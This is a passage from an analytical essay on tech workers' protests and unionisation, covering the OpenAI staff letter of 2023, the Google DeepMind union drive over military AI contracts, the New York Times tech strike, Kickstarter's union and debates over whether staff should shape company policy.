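The pledge clearly put pressure on companies to take a position, and each announcement made the next one easier. It is much less clear whether the pledge stopped the registry. No company had a contract to build one, so companies lost no revenue by promising not to, and the administration may have dropped the idea for legal or political reasons.

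The campaign against selling face recognition to the police took longer and asked companies to give up sales. In February 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published a study showing that commercial systems made more mistakes with women and people with darker skin. That May, the American Civil Liberties Union and dozens of other groups called on Amazon to stop supplying its Rekognition system to governments. About 500 Amazon employees made a similar demand in June, and a group of them wrote again in 2019 about Amazon's ties to immigration enforcement, but the company kept selling to the police.

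Amazon gave way in June 2020, during the mass protests over the murder of George Floyd. Two days after IBM announced that it would stop selling face recognition software, Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for a year, and in May 2021 it made the ban indefinite. Boag and colleagues argue that years of research and letters had given companies a ready-made concession to offer once the pressure became intense. That is plausible, but Amazon had ignored its own engineers since 2018, when their skills were no less scarce.

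### What 150 recorded actions can show

To see how tech workers usually protest, Boag and colleagues used Collective Action in Tech, an archive created by former tech workers, union organisers and a sociologist. Its founders searched a news database for articles about the industry in which a word such as "employee" appeared close to one such as "petition" or "protest". Boag and colleagues selected the 139 entries tagged "ethics" up to the end of 2021. Some entries described more than one act, which brought the total to 150 actions. They sorted these using the political scientist Gene Sharp's list of 198 methods of nonviolent action.

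Of the 150 actions, 73 were letters or petitions, 13 were assemblies, 11 were protest strikes and nine were attempts to build an alternative institution, such as a union. The archive contained no strike by a majority of a company's workers. Boag and colleagues think that a vocal 1% to 3% of staff could sometimes win in 2017 and 2018, but that companies then learned to wait out a few days of bad press.

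That judgement is reasonable, but it does not come from the count. The archive lists single actions rather than whole campaigns and does not consistently record how many people took part, so nobody can use it to calculate a success rate for letters or show that the rate fell.

The archive also depends heavily on journalists, most of them writing in English. Its entry on the Group of Nine, for example, carries the date of the Bloomberg article, not the date of the refusal. If the four sources had kept quiet, there might be no entry. Petitions that stalled after a dozen signatures are probably missing too, which would make protest look more successful than it is. However, the archive probably also lacks disputes that managers settled privately to avoid losing a particular researcher. Scarce skills should be most effective in those disputes, so the archive could understate their value.

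Office workers are also over-represented. The archive has 1.7 entries about white-collar workers for every one about blue-collar workers. The gap is wider in the subset that Boag and colleagues analysed, because half of the white-collar entries carry the "ethics" tag, compared with 9% of the blue-collar ones. The results therefore provide little evidence about data labellers or guards.

### OpenAI's staff threaten to leave

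The strongest evidence that scarce skills give staff power came after both papers. On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The following Monday, staff published their letter threatening to join him at a new Microsoft subsidiary unless the board reinstated him and resigned. About 500 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed when the letter came out, and the total soon passed 700. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had taken part in the dismissal as a board member.

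The board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI had the legal right to choose the chief executive, and Microsoft could not outvote it despite having committed about $13 billion. But over 90% of the staff, who had no union, threatened to quit, and if they had gone, the board would have had almost nobody to run the company. The staff won in two days. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and all but one of the directors who had removed him left the board.

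Few other employees could do what the OpenAI signers did. Microsoft's offer of jobs lowered the signers' risk and made their threat to leave believable. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to use its technology, so whole teams could have moved there and continued similar work. A researcher who leaves another company in protest can probably find a good job, but must usually start again without the old team, code or computers.

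The signers also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been preparing to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, and it went ahead after he came back. Many may have signed out of loyalty or because they thought the board had behaved badly, but they also had a financial reason, which staff who protest against a contract usually lack.

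Finally, signing carried little risk of punishment if the staff won, because Altman would return as chief executive and be grateful for their support. Mira Murati, the board's first choice to replace him, signed too, so an employee who refused was at odds with both. Google's staff had no such protection in 2018, when they asked Pichai to cancel a contract that his cloud division had fought to win.

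## The view that only a recognised union can bind a company

OpenAI's staff needed their employer to take a single action, but employees who want a company to stay out of weapons work need it to keep a promise for years, even after many of the petition's signatories have left. Supporters of recognised unions argue that scarce skills can't secure a promise like that, because staff have the most leverage during a dispute and management can go back on its word afterwards.

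Management can rewrite a policy alone, but it needs the union's consent to change a collective agreement, the contract the two sides have negotiated. The union also has officials and an income from dues, so someone is still responsible for objecting to a breach after the people who started the campaign have moved on. In the United States, a union can enforce its agreement in court. British law gives unions less help, which is a problem for the campaign at Google DeepMind.

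The organisers there also told Steinhorn that staff should unionise soon, before companies can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable too. If they are right, researchers' scarcity is a temporary advantage, and staff should use it to win protections that will outlast it.

### The pledge that Google withdrew

On 4 February 2025 Google deleted the list of uses that its AI Principles had ruled out since 2018, including weapons and some kinds of surveillance. In a blog post that day, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, argued that democracies should lead in developing AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security, among other aims. In the revised principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law but does not rule out any particular use.

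Google needed nobody's consent to do this. The list was company policy, so staff who had joined because of it had no agreement to enforce. One DeepMind employee told WIRED, "When I joined, we really made a big deal about the principles," according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the magazine's reporting, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026).

Google still accepts some limits. In April 2026 its spokeswoman Jenn Crider told The New York Times that it supported a consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weaponry "without appropriate human oversight". This position is narrower than the old pledge because it allows weapons with such oversight, and Google can change it just as easily.

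However, a union might never have obtained the pledge. Google published the pledge about two months after the Maven petition reached the press, perhaps partly because it knew it could revise the wording later. If staff had asked for a binding version, Google would have had more reason to refuse or to insist on weaker terms.

In an essay for Transformer, a publication about AI, a former DeepMind researcher recounts that Hassabis sought safety guarantees when he sold the company to Google. He at first wanted arrangements that did not rely on trust, but later decided to build trust and have a seat "at the table" when safety issues came up. The researcher objects that Hassabis had that seat for every contract the essay discusses, including the Pentagon deal.

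Some of the union's supporters also want a seat. In an interview with Nolan for *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026), one DeepMind researcher suggested a role in ethics reviews, in deployment decisions or even on Alphabet's board. The same objection applies to this proposal, unless the union's members are prepared to stop work when management overrules their representative.

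### The campaign at Google DeepMind

The push for a union in London began in the same month that Google deleted the pledge. According to the Financial Times, about 300 of DeepMind's London staff were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union (CWU) by April 2025. The CWU mainly represents postal and telecoms workers but has a branch for the technology industry.

The Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) records an earlier joint application by the CWU and Unite, one of Britain's largest unions, covering Google UK Limited. It evidently did not lead to recognition, because a DeepMind spokesperson told Nolan in May 2026 that neither DeepMind nor Google UK had a recognised union.

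By then the unions were concentrating on DeepMind. The CWU asked its members there whether to seek recognition, and 98% voted in favour. Only union members could vote, though several headlines described the ballot as one of DeepMind's workers in general. The CWU announced the percentage but not the number of voters. People who have already joined a union are likely to want it recognised, so the result is weak evidence of what the rest of the office wants.

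On 5 May 2026, a week after Google agreed to let the US military use its models for classified work, the unions wrote to management to request recognition. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* lists the organisers' demands:

- an end to the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military;
- the return of the pledge on weapons and surveillance;
- an independent body to oversee ethics;
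- a right for each employee to refuse, on moral grounds, to contribute to a project.

John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, wrote that he hoped the unions would not need to use the legal procedure. The letter gave Google ten working days to recognise them or take another step, such as agreeing to mediated talks.

A company spokesperson told Nolan that the request was a standard step at a very early stage, that there had been "no vote to unionize", and that Google had always valued "constructive dialogue with employees". The remark about the vote was accurate because only union members had been asked.

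On 19 May, the last day of the deadline, Google DeepMind's leaders wrote to Chadfield refusing voluntary recognition but offering to meet through Acas, the public service that helps British employers and unions settle disputes. In *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026), the Communication Workers Union welcomed the offer and predicted a formal ballot within months. The offer opened a period of 20 working days for talks, which the two sides could agree to extend, and so delayed any legal process that might force recognition, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026).

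The talks failed, and after several meetings staff felt that management was not taking their demands seriously. Chadfield told WIRED that Google had handed the matter to human resources and labour relations staff, who treated it as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Tom Hewett, a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, replied that the company had listened both to employees who wanted a union and to those who did not, and had "acted in good faith from the outset". Labour relations staff normally handle talks about recognition, but they are unlikely to have any say over military contracts, so organisers who came to discuss those contracts were probably talking to the wrong people.

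On 12 November, almost five months after the original 20 days ran out, the two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee for confirmation that they had enough support for a ballot. Organisers emailed all UK staff the same day, urging them to vote and asking for "a say in how AI is developed and deployed". They hope that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic in Britain will follow their example. Another union, Prospect, had recently gained access to Google's UK offices to recruit members, as Stan (2026) reports in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*.

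### The coming ballot

In mid-November, organisers expected a ballot of DeepMind's London staff "in the coming months". Steinhorn wrote on 1 December that the staff would vote soon, but gave no date and did not mention an order from the committee. The unions therefore still expected a ballot, but none had been scheduled.

Accounts also differ on how many people the union would represent. WIRED reported roughly 1,000 staff in product-focused roles, the CWU refers to more than 1,000 workers, and Steinhorn gives 1,200. Some of the difference may be rounding, but employers and unions also often disagree about who belongs in the bargaining unit. The CWU's technology branch is seeking recognition for British staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, and the two sides could not agree on how to treat managers. The committee scheduled a hearing for 29 October, according to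 Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026). A similar dispute at DeepMind could affect the result of the ballot, because a sceptical team would be able to vote if it were added to the unit.

Since a union now needs only a majority of the votes cast, a low turnout would not stop it from winning. If 601 people voted in a unit of 1,200, 301 votes, about a quarter of the unit, would be enough. Under the old rule the union would have needed at least 480. The organisers told Steinhorn they hope more than half of the office will vote. A union with the active support of only a quarter of its unit would have the legal right to bargain, but management might reasonably doubt that it could organise a strike.

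The unions could also lose. On 26 November, British staff at Rockstar Games, which makes *Grand Theft Auto*, voted against recognising a different union. *Rockstar workers vote against union recognition deal* (Kerr, 2026) reports a turnout of 1,544 people, or 93.2% of those eligible. The company said the result reflected strong support for its "direct relationships" with staff. Rockstar's employees had just released one of the most eagerly awaited games in years and were presumably hard to replace. DeepMind's staff have a different grievance, but their organisers can't assume that a workforce with valuable skills will want a union.

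### Pay, hours and holiday

Even if the unions win the ballot, Google will not have to negotiate with them about its military work. When the Central Arbitration Committee orders recognition, the employer has to bargain only over pay, hours and holiday, unless both sides agree to add other subjects.

Google has kept to this narrow definition. It told the news agency AFP in May that it had declined a request "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). Steinhorn reports that the company now argues that staff cannot negotiate over which contracts and technologies they work on.

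The unions have used the same words. Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*, open to staff across Google's British offices, asks for collective bargaining "covering Pay, Hours & Holidays" and does not mention the military. Unions often circulated petitions like this to show the Central Arbitration Committee that most workers in a bargaining unit were likely to support recognition, a requirement the government dropped in April 2026, according to *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025*.

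The wording follows the law, so it does not mean the unions have given up their other demands. Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026) reports that the CWU said publicly on the day of the letter that the workers were "seeking an end to use of Google AI by Israel and the US military". But many people joined because of military work, and the legal process cannot by itself give them any say over it. Google refused voluntary recognition, which could have covered any subject both sides accepted. That left the unions with a procedure that can force the company to negotiate, but only on subjects that few of the organisers had complained about.

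British law also undermines the claim that a collective agreement binds the employer. Courts presume that such an agreement is not a legally enforceable contract unless it is in writing and states that it is enforceable. Terms on matters such as pay are normally enforceable anyway, because they become part of each employee's contract. A promise not to supply an army would be much harder to enforce this way, since it is not a term of anyone's job. If the two sides can't agree on how to negotiate, the committee can impose a procedure that the courts will enforce. The procedure requires the employer to meet the union and discuss its claims, but not to accept them.

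Recognition would nevertheless give the union regular meetings with management and a right to some of the information it needs for bargaining, neither of which a petition can secure. Once the committee has ordered recognition, an employer normally has to wait three years before trying to end it. The union could also offer to accept a smaller pay rise in return for a clause on military work, and highly paid researchers may be more willing than most employees to make that trade. But Google would agree only if it feared what the staff might do otherwise. Winning the ballot would not give DeepMind's staff any new power to strike, because British unions can already call strikes without recognition.

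Restoring the old pledge might not be enough either. According to Fortune (2026), Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist who had tried to prevent the Pentagon agreement, wrote after Google signed it that the company could not veto how the military used its models. So the union would need Google to renegotiate or leave that agreement, as well as promise not to sign another like it.

### A right to refuse work

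The proposed right to refuse work would fit employment law better than a ban on military customers, because it concerns what a company can require of a particular employee. Google and the union could write it into individual contracts, which courts can enforce even when the collective agreement is not binding. Google could still refuse to discuss it, since it is not about pay, hours or holiday.

The organisers told Steinhorn they want to be able to withdraw their work from technology that could help governments kill civilians indiscriminately or carry out surveillance. Health workers in Britain have a comparable right. Under the Abortion Act 1967, a doctor or nurse with a conscientious objection can decline to take part in an abortion, except when it is needed to save the patient's life or prevent grave permanent injury. Hospitals still provide abortions because other staff are willing.

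A right to refuse at DeepMind would probably have a similar effect. Objectors could keep their jobs without doing work they believe is wrong, and Google would assign that work to someone else. Someone in Sofia Liguori's position might have stayed. The military would lose the technology only if so many skilled people refused that managers could not staff the project.

Deciding which work the right covers would also be difficult. A researcher who makes Gemini better at planning improves it for every customer, including an army. Most researchers would never have a reason to use a right that covered only projects designed for the military. Google would be very unlikely to accept a right to refuse anything the military might use, because that would cover most of the work on Gemini. A workable agreement would probably have to name particular tasks or customers and appoint someone to settle disputes.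 The independent ethics body that staff have asked for could do this, if Google had to follow its decisions.

### Research strikes

DeepMind staff have also discussed a "research strike", in which they would stop work likely to significantly improve Gemini and other core products. Computer Weekly reported in May that staff around the world were considering one. Nolan, relying on the CWU, described research strikes as part of the campaign, but neither article describes one that had taken place. Liguori told Steinhorn in December that she was not claiming a strike was close.

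In an ordinary strike, the people who keep a service running walk out and customers quickly notice. During a research strike, staff could keep Gemini running while its next version fell behind rivals' models. This would hurt an employer that competes mainly on model quality, without angering the public. Managers would also find it hard to stop, because many research ideas fail and they can't easily tell whether a researcher is holding back a good idea or hasn't had one.

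The same uncertainty makes it hard for strikers to check whether their colleagues are taking part, and outsiders would see no picket line. An individual researcher might be tempted to publish a promising result and let others make the sacrifice, which is Olson's free-rider problem again. The effects might also take months to appear, so a research strike would put little pressure on a company that was about to sign a contract.

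A full strike would be a clearer threat. Liguori thinks AI companies could not withstand one, since their systems need the constant upkeep that Belfield described. Both kinds of strike carry legal risks. Refusing part of a job usually breaches an employment contract, and a British employer may withhold pay for it. Staff have much stronger protection from dismissal if their union has first held a formal strike ballot and the dispute is mainly about employment matters, such as workers' terms or duties. A strike for the right to refuse work would therefore be easier to defend in court than a strike against a government's war.

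### The Alphabet Workers Union

The Alphabet Workers Union, formed by Google staff in the United States, did not ask for an election when it went public. To win one, it would have needed a majority in a defined bargaining unit, which would have been hard at a company with about 135,000 employees. An election among Google's own staff would also have left out contractors. As a minority union, it could accept both engineers and contractors and campaign on any subject, including military work.

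The union has remained small, with about 1,400 members in 2023. Alphabet employed more than 180,000 people by then, so the union would have represented less than 1% of them even if every member had been a direct employee.

Without recognition, the Alphabet Workers Union had little influence over company policy. When Google deleted its pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance in 2025, the union's president, Parul Koul, criticised the company for acting without input from employees or the public, but the union could not reverse the decision. Recognition might not have helped much, because American law generally lets a company choose its products and customers without bargaining, although it must bargain over the effects on jobs and working conditions.

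The union has achieved more for contractors, who mostly wanted better pay and job security. Besides the reinstatement of Shannon Wait, it campaigned for the raters who assess Google's search results and advertisements. In January 2023, their employer, a Google supplier called RaterLabs, raised pay from as little as $10 an hour to at least $14. The raters got this without a collective agreement, so the supplier could reverse it. But a pay cut would immediately affect every rater, whereas staff can more easily ignore a change to a page of principles, which costs them no money.

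A group of contractors who worked on YouTube Music in Austin, Texas, for the outsourcing company Cognizant did seek formal recognition. In April 2023 they voted 41 to 0 for the Alphabet Workers Union to represent them. The NLRB treated Google as their joint employer, so Google had to bargain alongside Cognizant. Google refused, arguing that it did not employ them, and in January 2024 the board ruled that the refusal was unlawful. The following month, Cognizant's contract with Google ended and the whole team lost its work on YouTube Music. Google said that the contract had expired as planned. Despite the vote and the ruling, the contractors never got a collective agreement.

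## The view that open workplace disputes must come before a union

In *Against Tech Oligarchy* (Haymarket Books, September 2026), JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine argue that tech workers should not start with the standard American route to a union. They think staff should first pick open fights with management over specific grievances and leave the idea of a union until much later. The contractors at YouTube Music took the standard route and never got a union contract.

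Tan and Redwine both spent years promoting the method they now criticise. Tan worked in Microsoft's cloud division and later joined a successful union drive by graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Redwine helped form the union at Kickstarter. They began to change their minds in 2022, while helping Twitter employees organise in secret.

Those employees called themselves the Starlings. Jacobin's *Reckoning With the Failures of Tech Worker Organizing* (2026) recounts that they noted which colleagues favoured a union, held private conversations and kept out of management's sight while they worked towards a majority. Then Elon Musk bought the company and laid off half the staff in a first round of cuts, which fell heavily on teams where the union had organisers. In the Engelberg Center's *Book Event*, Redwine recalls that Musk eventually dismissed 80% of the workforce,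 and that he froze the company's code when he heard about plans for a strike. By the end, only one member of the organising committee still worked there, according to Open Society Foundations' *Can Tech Workers Take on the Oligarchs?*

The Twitter union drive alone is weak evidence against quiet organising, because hardly any group could survive losing 80% of its potential members. The drive had also grown out of an open dispute. Lansing's *How to Seize the Means of Tech Production* (2026) reports that after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, hundreds of employees signed a letter that pushed the company into removing Donald Trump's account, and that this success gave the union drive its momentum. But Redwine says that she and Tan then tried several more campaigns at other companies and saw the same method fail repeatedly.

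### How the usual drive works

The usual method, which Tan and Redwine call the "recognition playbook", is to build a majority, win an election and then bargain for a first contract. Jane McAlevey made the best-known case for careful preparation in *No Shortcuts* (2016), though she wanted much more than a bare majority.

Organisers start by mapping the workplace. They list everyone in the proposed bargaining unit, with each person's team, office and friends, and find out whom people go to for advice. McAlevey called those trusted colleagues "organic leaders". They are often good at their jobs and uninterested in unions, whereas the keenest activists may have few followers. Shepherd, Roskill and colleagues (2025) studied this approach, which they call "network-driven organizing", in a campaign at Walmart, where organisers chose whom to spend time on according to how they thought the workers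 were connected.

One-to-one conversations come next. The organiser asks what a colleague would change at work, and mostly listens. The organiser also describes what managers are likely to say about the union, so that the colleague recognises those arguments when managers make them. The conversation should end with the organiser asking the colleague to do something specific, such as speak to two teammates. Afterwards the organiser scores the colleague, typically from one for an active supporter to five for a firm opponent.

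People often promise more than they will do, so organisers check the scores with structure tests. They might ask everyone to sign a petition that colleagues can read, then wear a badge, then appear in a group photograph. If only three of a team's 20 members sign, the organisers go back to that team before they try anything riskier.

McAlevey wanted a supermajority, well above half, before a union faced an election, and around 90% before a strike. Some supporters will drop away once the employer starts to campaign. If 55% of staff favour a union and the employer changes the minds of a quarter of those supporters, support falls to about 41% and the union loses. With 70% at the start, it would still have 52.5%.

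Secrecy protects the first people to join, as it does with conditional promises to sign a petition. Nahmias (2021) cites older research in which organising led by ordinary members expanded unions more than other approaches, but that research mostly covers industries where a strike visibly stops production.

### Why staff may not know their own leverage

When workers leave an assembly line, the factory makes nothing and profits stop. Tan told Blanc for *How Can Tech Workers Defeat the Oligarchy?* (2026) that the usual union drive assumes workers know their leverage before they start. In technology, however, a day's work may be worth nothing or may earn a fortune, depending on events outside the worker's control. Many staff also work on future products, so a strike by them, such as a research strike at DeepMind, would be slow to hurt the company.

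Redwine added that different teams probably have different kinds of leverage and have to find out what theirs is. A small dispute could help them do this. In a hypothetical case, six engineers who take turns repairing failures at night jointly refuse extra shifts until the company pays for them. They learn that their work is urgent if managers agree the next morning, or that a contractor can replace them if managers calmly hand the work to one, and they learn this before anyone has risked a strike. A structure test would only have shown how many of the six were willing to act.

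The two organisers also want workers to start early so that they get practice. They told Open Society Foundations that the usual union drive taught workers to put off the fight with their bosses when they most needed experience of it. Redwine also thinks the big cloud companies are so large that winning recognition at one could take a decade or more, which would not help staff who want their employer to drop an immigration-enforcement contract now.

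There are good reasons to hesitate before accepting this view. The employer also learns from a small dispute, and after a night without repairs it can train replacements before the staff try anything bigger. The first people to take part are as exposed as the first signers of a petition. An open dispute also attracts people who already care about its subject, while mapping the workplace forces organisers to talk to everybody else. Blanc had heard that minority unions in technology sometimes became "cliquey pockets of self-selecting leftists". Tan replied that a union without a majority is the realistic option at a very large company.

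A harder problem is that Tan and Redwine, in their own history of the industry, argue that technology executives moved to the political right partly to suppress their employees' activism. If so, the open disputes of the 2010s helped provoke the crackdown, and new ones could provoke more. Tan and Redwine could answer that the Starlings kept quiet and lost anyway.

Schneider, in *Tech's Turn to Trump was a Labor Story*, agrees about the crackdown but draws almost the opposite lesson. He thinks tech workers exaggerate how different their industry is, and he wants them to join established unions with members in many trades, such as his, the Communications Workers of America, instead of forming small groups of their own. The union's experience in other industries would help staff run a campaign, but a team of engineers could not learn from it which of their tasks the company can't do without.

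### Whether social protest leads to labour organising

Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025) tested part of this view in *Unlikely Organizers*, published in *ILR Review*. They assembled a data set on engineers, product managers and designers in the technology industry and distinguished two kinds of activism. Social activism concerns the effect of a company's work on the world, as in the Maven petition. Labour activism concerns "bread-and-butter" matters such as pay and job security.

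Periods of intense social activism came before periods of heightened labour activism. The researchers then used regression to estimate how the two were related within companies, holding other measured factors constant. Social activism at a company made labour activism there more likely six months to a year later. This link within companies is more informative than the overall rise in activism, which could have had many causes.

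Tan and colleagues explain the link using an idea from the sociologist Rick Fantasia, who argued in *Cultures of Solidarity* (1988) that workers often come to trust one another during a conflict, not before it. On this account, professionals protest because they want their work to benefit society. Protesting together gives them allies and brings them into conflict with management. They then start to think of themselves as employees who need protection, and take up the issues of pay and job security as well.

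The order of events can't prove that one caused the other, because something else may have caused both. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 companies have managers who anger their staff. Half of these companies have a social protest one year, and 40% have a labour dispute the next, whether or not there was a protest. At the other 800 companies, the chance of each is 5%. Protest has no effect at all in this invented industry, yet the totals suggest a strong one:

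| | Companies | Labour dispute the next year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social protest | 140 | 42 | 30% |
| No social protest | 860 | 78 | 9% |

Researchers can control for a trait that stays the same, such as a company's size, by comparing each company with itself over time. It is much harder to control for a change that angers staff in several ways at once, such as the arrival of a new chief executive. Organisers who already want a union may also choose a popular social cause as their first structure test, in which case the plan for a union came before the protest. Press coverage could also add to the pattern, because reporters who have covered one dispute at a company have sources there when the next one starts.

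The finding fits Tan and Redwine's argument but supports only one step of it. More labour activism does not necessarily lead to a union that wins a contract or lasts. The finding also does not show that staff discovered their leverage during the earlier protests, or that they did better than colleagues elsewhere who organised quietly.

### The New York Times strike

Tan and Redwine's main example of misjudged leverage is a strike by technical staff at The New York Times. The Times Tech Guild represents 600 to 700 engineers, product managers, analysts and designers, who won their union election in March 2022. They still had no contract after two and a half years of bargaining. Poynter (2024) reports that about 95% voted in September 2024 to authorise a strike. They walked out on 4 November, the day before the presidential election, and stayed out for eight days.

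Readers saw little difference during the strike. The website had no major failures and most of its election features worked, according to The Objective's *New York Times Tech Guild strike exposes frictions in solidarity* (2024). The union said that the "needle", a dial on the website that forecasts the result, was not live on election night. It also complained of slow apps and hundreds of thousands of broken links in emails, according to TheWrap's *New York Times Tech Workers End Strike Without Deal* (2024). The Times reported that the needle had run. Both may be partly right, because the union also said that the forecasts for individual states were missing, according to MediaPost's *'The New York Times' Tech Workers End Strike Without A Contract*.

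About 400 people, including many contractors and an estimated 100 union members, kept the technology working that week. Two executives wrote to staff that the strike had achieved nothing except to cost each striker 2.3% of a year's wages, or more than $3,500 on average. Those figures imply average pay of about $150,000.

Tan told Blanc that the union had followed the usual method. It was militant, picked the most important day of the year and had high participation, yet "nothing (major) broke". By McAlevey's standard, participation may have been too low. If 100 of nearly 700 members went to work, at most 86% were on strike, which is below the 90% she wanted. But most of the people who covered for the strikers were not in the union, so full participation might not have stopped the website either, which makes Tan's explanation the better one on this point.

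The outcome is harder to square with his account. On 11 December, a month after the strike ended, the union and the company reached a tentative three-year contract, which members were due to vote on eight days later. The terms that the NewsGuild of New York (2024) announced included:

- "just cause" protection, meaning that the company needs a good reason to dismiss someone;
- guaranteed raises of up to 8.25%, with the largest for the lowest-paid;
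- extra pay for being on call;
- a guarantee of flexible schedules that combine home and office work;
- better protection for workers on visas.

The talks had mainly been about pay, dismissals and office attendance. Even the largest guaranteed raise comes to only about 2.7% a year over three years, so the union probably gained more on job security than on pay.

Benjamin Harnett, an engineer and union representative, had predicted a better offer. He told The Objective that the company had always insisted it would not concede, then conceded some weeks after each earlier protest at the paper. He also said that the strike had affected targeted advertising and subscriber recruitment in ways readers would not notice. But talks had already sped up after the vote to authorise a strike, so the threat may have achieved as much as the strike did.

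Outside support may also have helped. The union asked subscribers not to play Wordle or use the cooking app during the strike, and supporters gave its strike fund more than $250,000. Subscribers who stay away can hurt a business even when its software works. The union may therefore have had leverage that did not depend on engineers, which fits Tan and Redwine's advice to keep looking for leverage.

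### Kickstarter from the dismissals to the latest contract

Kickstarter's union began with an open dispute. In August 2018, managers decided to remove a comic called *Always Punch Nazis* from the crowdfunding site after the right-wing outlet Breitbart complained that it encouraged violence. Employees who reviewed projects had judged that it broke no rules. Staff objected at a company meeting, and managers backed down. Some staff then began to organise and announced a union campaign in March 2019.

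Kickstarter would not recognise the union without an election. That summer it dismissed three of the most visible organisers, including Redwine, who had just had her most successful quarter. Lansing describes the dismissals as illegal retaliation, but the company's chief executive said that nobody had lost a job for organising. According to Lansing, the dismissals persuaded some undecided colleagues to support the union. The union won the election in February 2020 by 46 votes to 37. It would have lost if five of its supporters had voted the other way, so it may have won because of the dismissals.

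Even without a contract, the union negotiated four months of severance pay when Kickstarter cut its staff during the pandemic in 2020. Members did not ratify a first contract until June 2022, more than two years after the vote.

In October 2025 Kickstarter's staff went on strike for about six weeks, mainly to protect their four-day week and raise the lowest salaries. The contract that followed lets them strike over their schedule if the two sides can't agree on it, but they have to wait 12 weeks first. That is less secure than a fixed four-day week, since they might have to strike again to keep it. In late October the strikers asked Kickstarter to pay for the next month of their health insurance, and it agreed. Few companies would do the same, and in the United States losing insurance can end a strike sooner than losing wages.

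The Kickstarter case supports Tan and Redwine's view that disputes come first, since the staff fought together over the comic before they asked for a union. But the union also won recognition in an election and bargained a contract, the route Redwine now discourages. The election had fewer than 100 voters, who could all know one another. At a company with 100,000 employees, a dispute over one decision might never reach most of the people whose votes the union would need.

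### Taking a job in order to organise

Organisers can recruit the first volunteers without waiting for a suitable dispute by "salting", in which a person takes a job at a non-union workplace in order to organise it from inside. The practice has a long history in the American building trades. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1995 that workers keep their legal protection as employees even if a union is also paying them. Jaz Brisack, a salt who worked as a barista, helped organise a Starbucks café in Buffalo, New York, whose staff voted for a union in December 2021. Workers at hundreds of other Starbucks cafés later voted for a union too.

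A salt can help with either approach, by mapping the workplace and talking to colleagues privately, or by being the first to object openly when managers do something unpopular. In Granovetter's model, one such person could make a large difference. Suppose a salt joined the imaginary office where the petition stopped at one name, and signed without waiting for anyone else. With two names on the petition, the two colleagues with a threshold of 2 would sign, their names would bring in the next people, and the whole office would end up signing.

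Some colleagues will feel deceived if they learn that a salt took the job in order to organise, and they may give the salt's signature less weight because the salt had less to lose. A newly hired salt also lacks the standing that made the Group of Nine so influential at Google, and must earn it by doing the job well.

Salting is also much harder at an AI company than at a café. Research jobs are scarce, and candidates need years of training before they can apply. A union can't easily provide that training, so the most likely salts are engineers who already have the skills and choose an employer with organising in mind. Tan and Redwine's argument suggests salts should look for teams that could quickly disrupt the business. But a salt at a fast-growing company receives shares like everyone else, and after a year or two may have as much to lose by speaking up as any other employee.

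## The case against staff deciding company policy

Staff who petition, strike or try to unionise presume that they should have some say over whom their employer supplies. Many executives and officials, and some employees, disagree. They argue that elected governments should decide how a country defends itself, and that a company's directors answer to its owners. These are mainly claims about who has the right to decide, so surveys cannot settle them. Critics also say that protesters speak for few of their colleagues, and that a less careful company will take whatever work a careful one refuses. There is some evidence on both of these factual claims.

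### Elected governments and national defence

Voters choose the politicians who decide when to use force and can remove them at the next election, but they have no such control over engineers. If Google's staff can keep a technology from the armed forces because they dislike a war, they have a power over defence that nurses and bus drivers lack.

Alexander Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, wrote in August 2020 of the people the country sends into danger that his company had "a duty to give them what they need to do their job". Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, said "this country is in trouble" if big technology companies turn their backs on the Pentagon. *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) quotes both men, whose companies sell to the US government. It also reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, justified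 bidding for the JEDI contract in 2018 by saying that the people who defend the country need support and that taking part would give Microsoft a voice in how the military uses new technology. Microsoft refused some employees' request to withdraw, and won the contract in 2019.

Google's leaders now make a similar case. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, told staff in April 2026 that working with governments on national security "will help democracies benefit from responsible technologies", according to *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations*. Demis Hassabis has said that the world has become more dangerous and nobody can assume democratic values will win.

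But a refusal to sell leaves the decision about defence with the government, which can buy from another company, build the system itself or ask the legislature to compel a supplier. Except under conscription, democracies also let citizens choose not to work for the army. An engineer who won't build a targeting system is using the same freedom as a graduate who never applies to an arms company. This reply would be weaker if only one company could do the work, because its staff could then decide what the army could do. In 2026, however, a Pentagon official listed eight companies with new agreements to supply the department.

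The Pentagon's contracts allow "any lawful" use, which in principle leaves legislators to set the limits, but they have not dealt with much of what AI makes possible. Legal experts told Nolan that US authorities can lawfully buy data about Americans from brokers and have AI analyse it, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance. In a commentary for the security think tank CNAS (2026), a former government chief risk officer argues that officials should also ask "Is it wise?" because lawmaking trails technology.

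Alex Turner, whose proposal Hassabis passed to policy staff, tried to respect legislators' authority. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he explains that under his proposal Google would have set its own limits, but could have dropped them once Congress passed substantial legislation on the same uses. A critic could reply that the Pentagon's leaders also answer to an elected president, so they can speak for voters without a new law.

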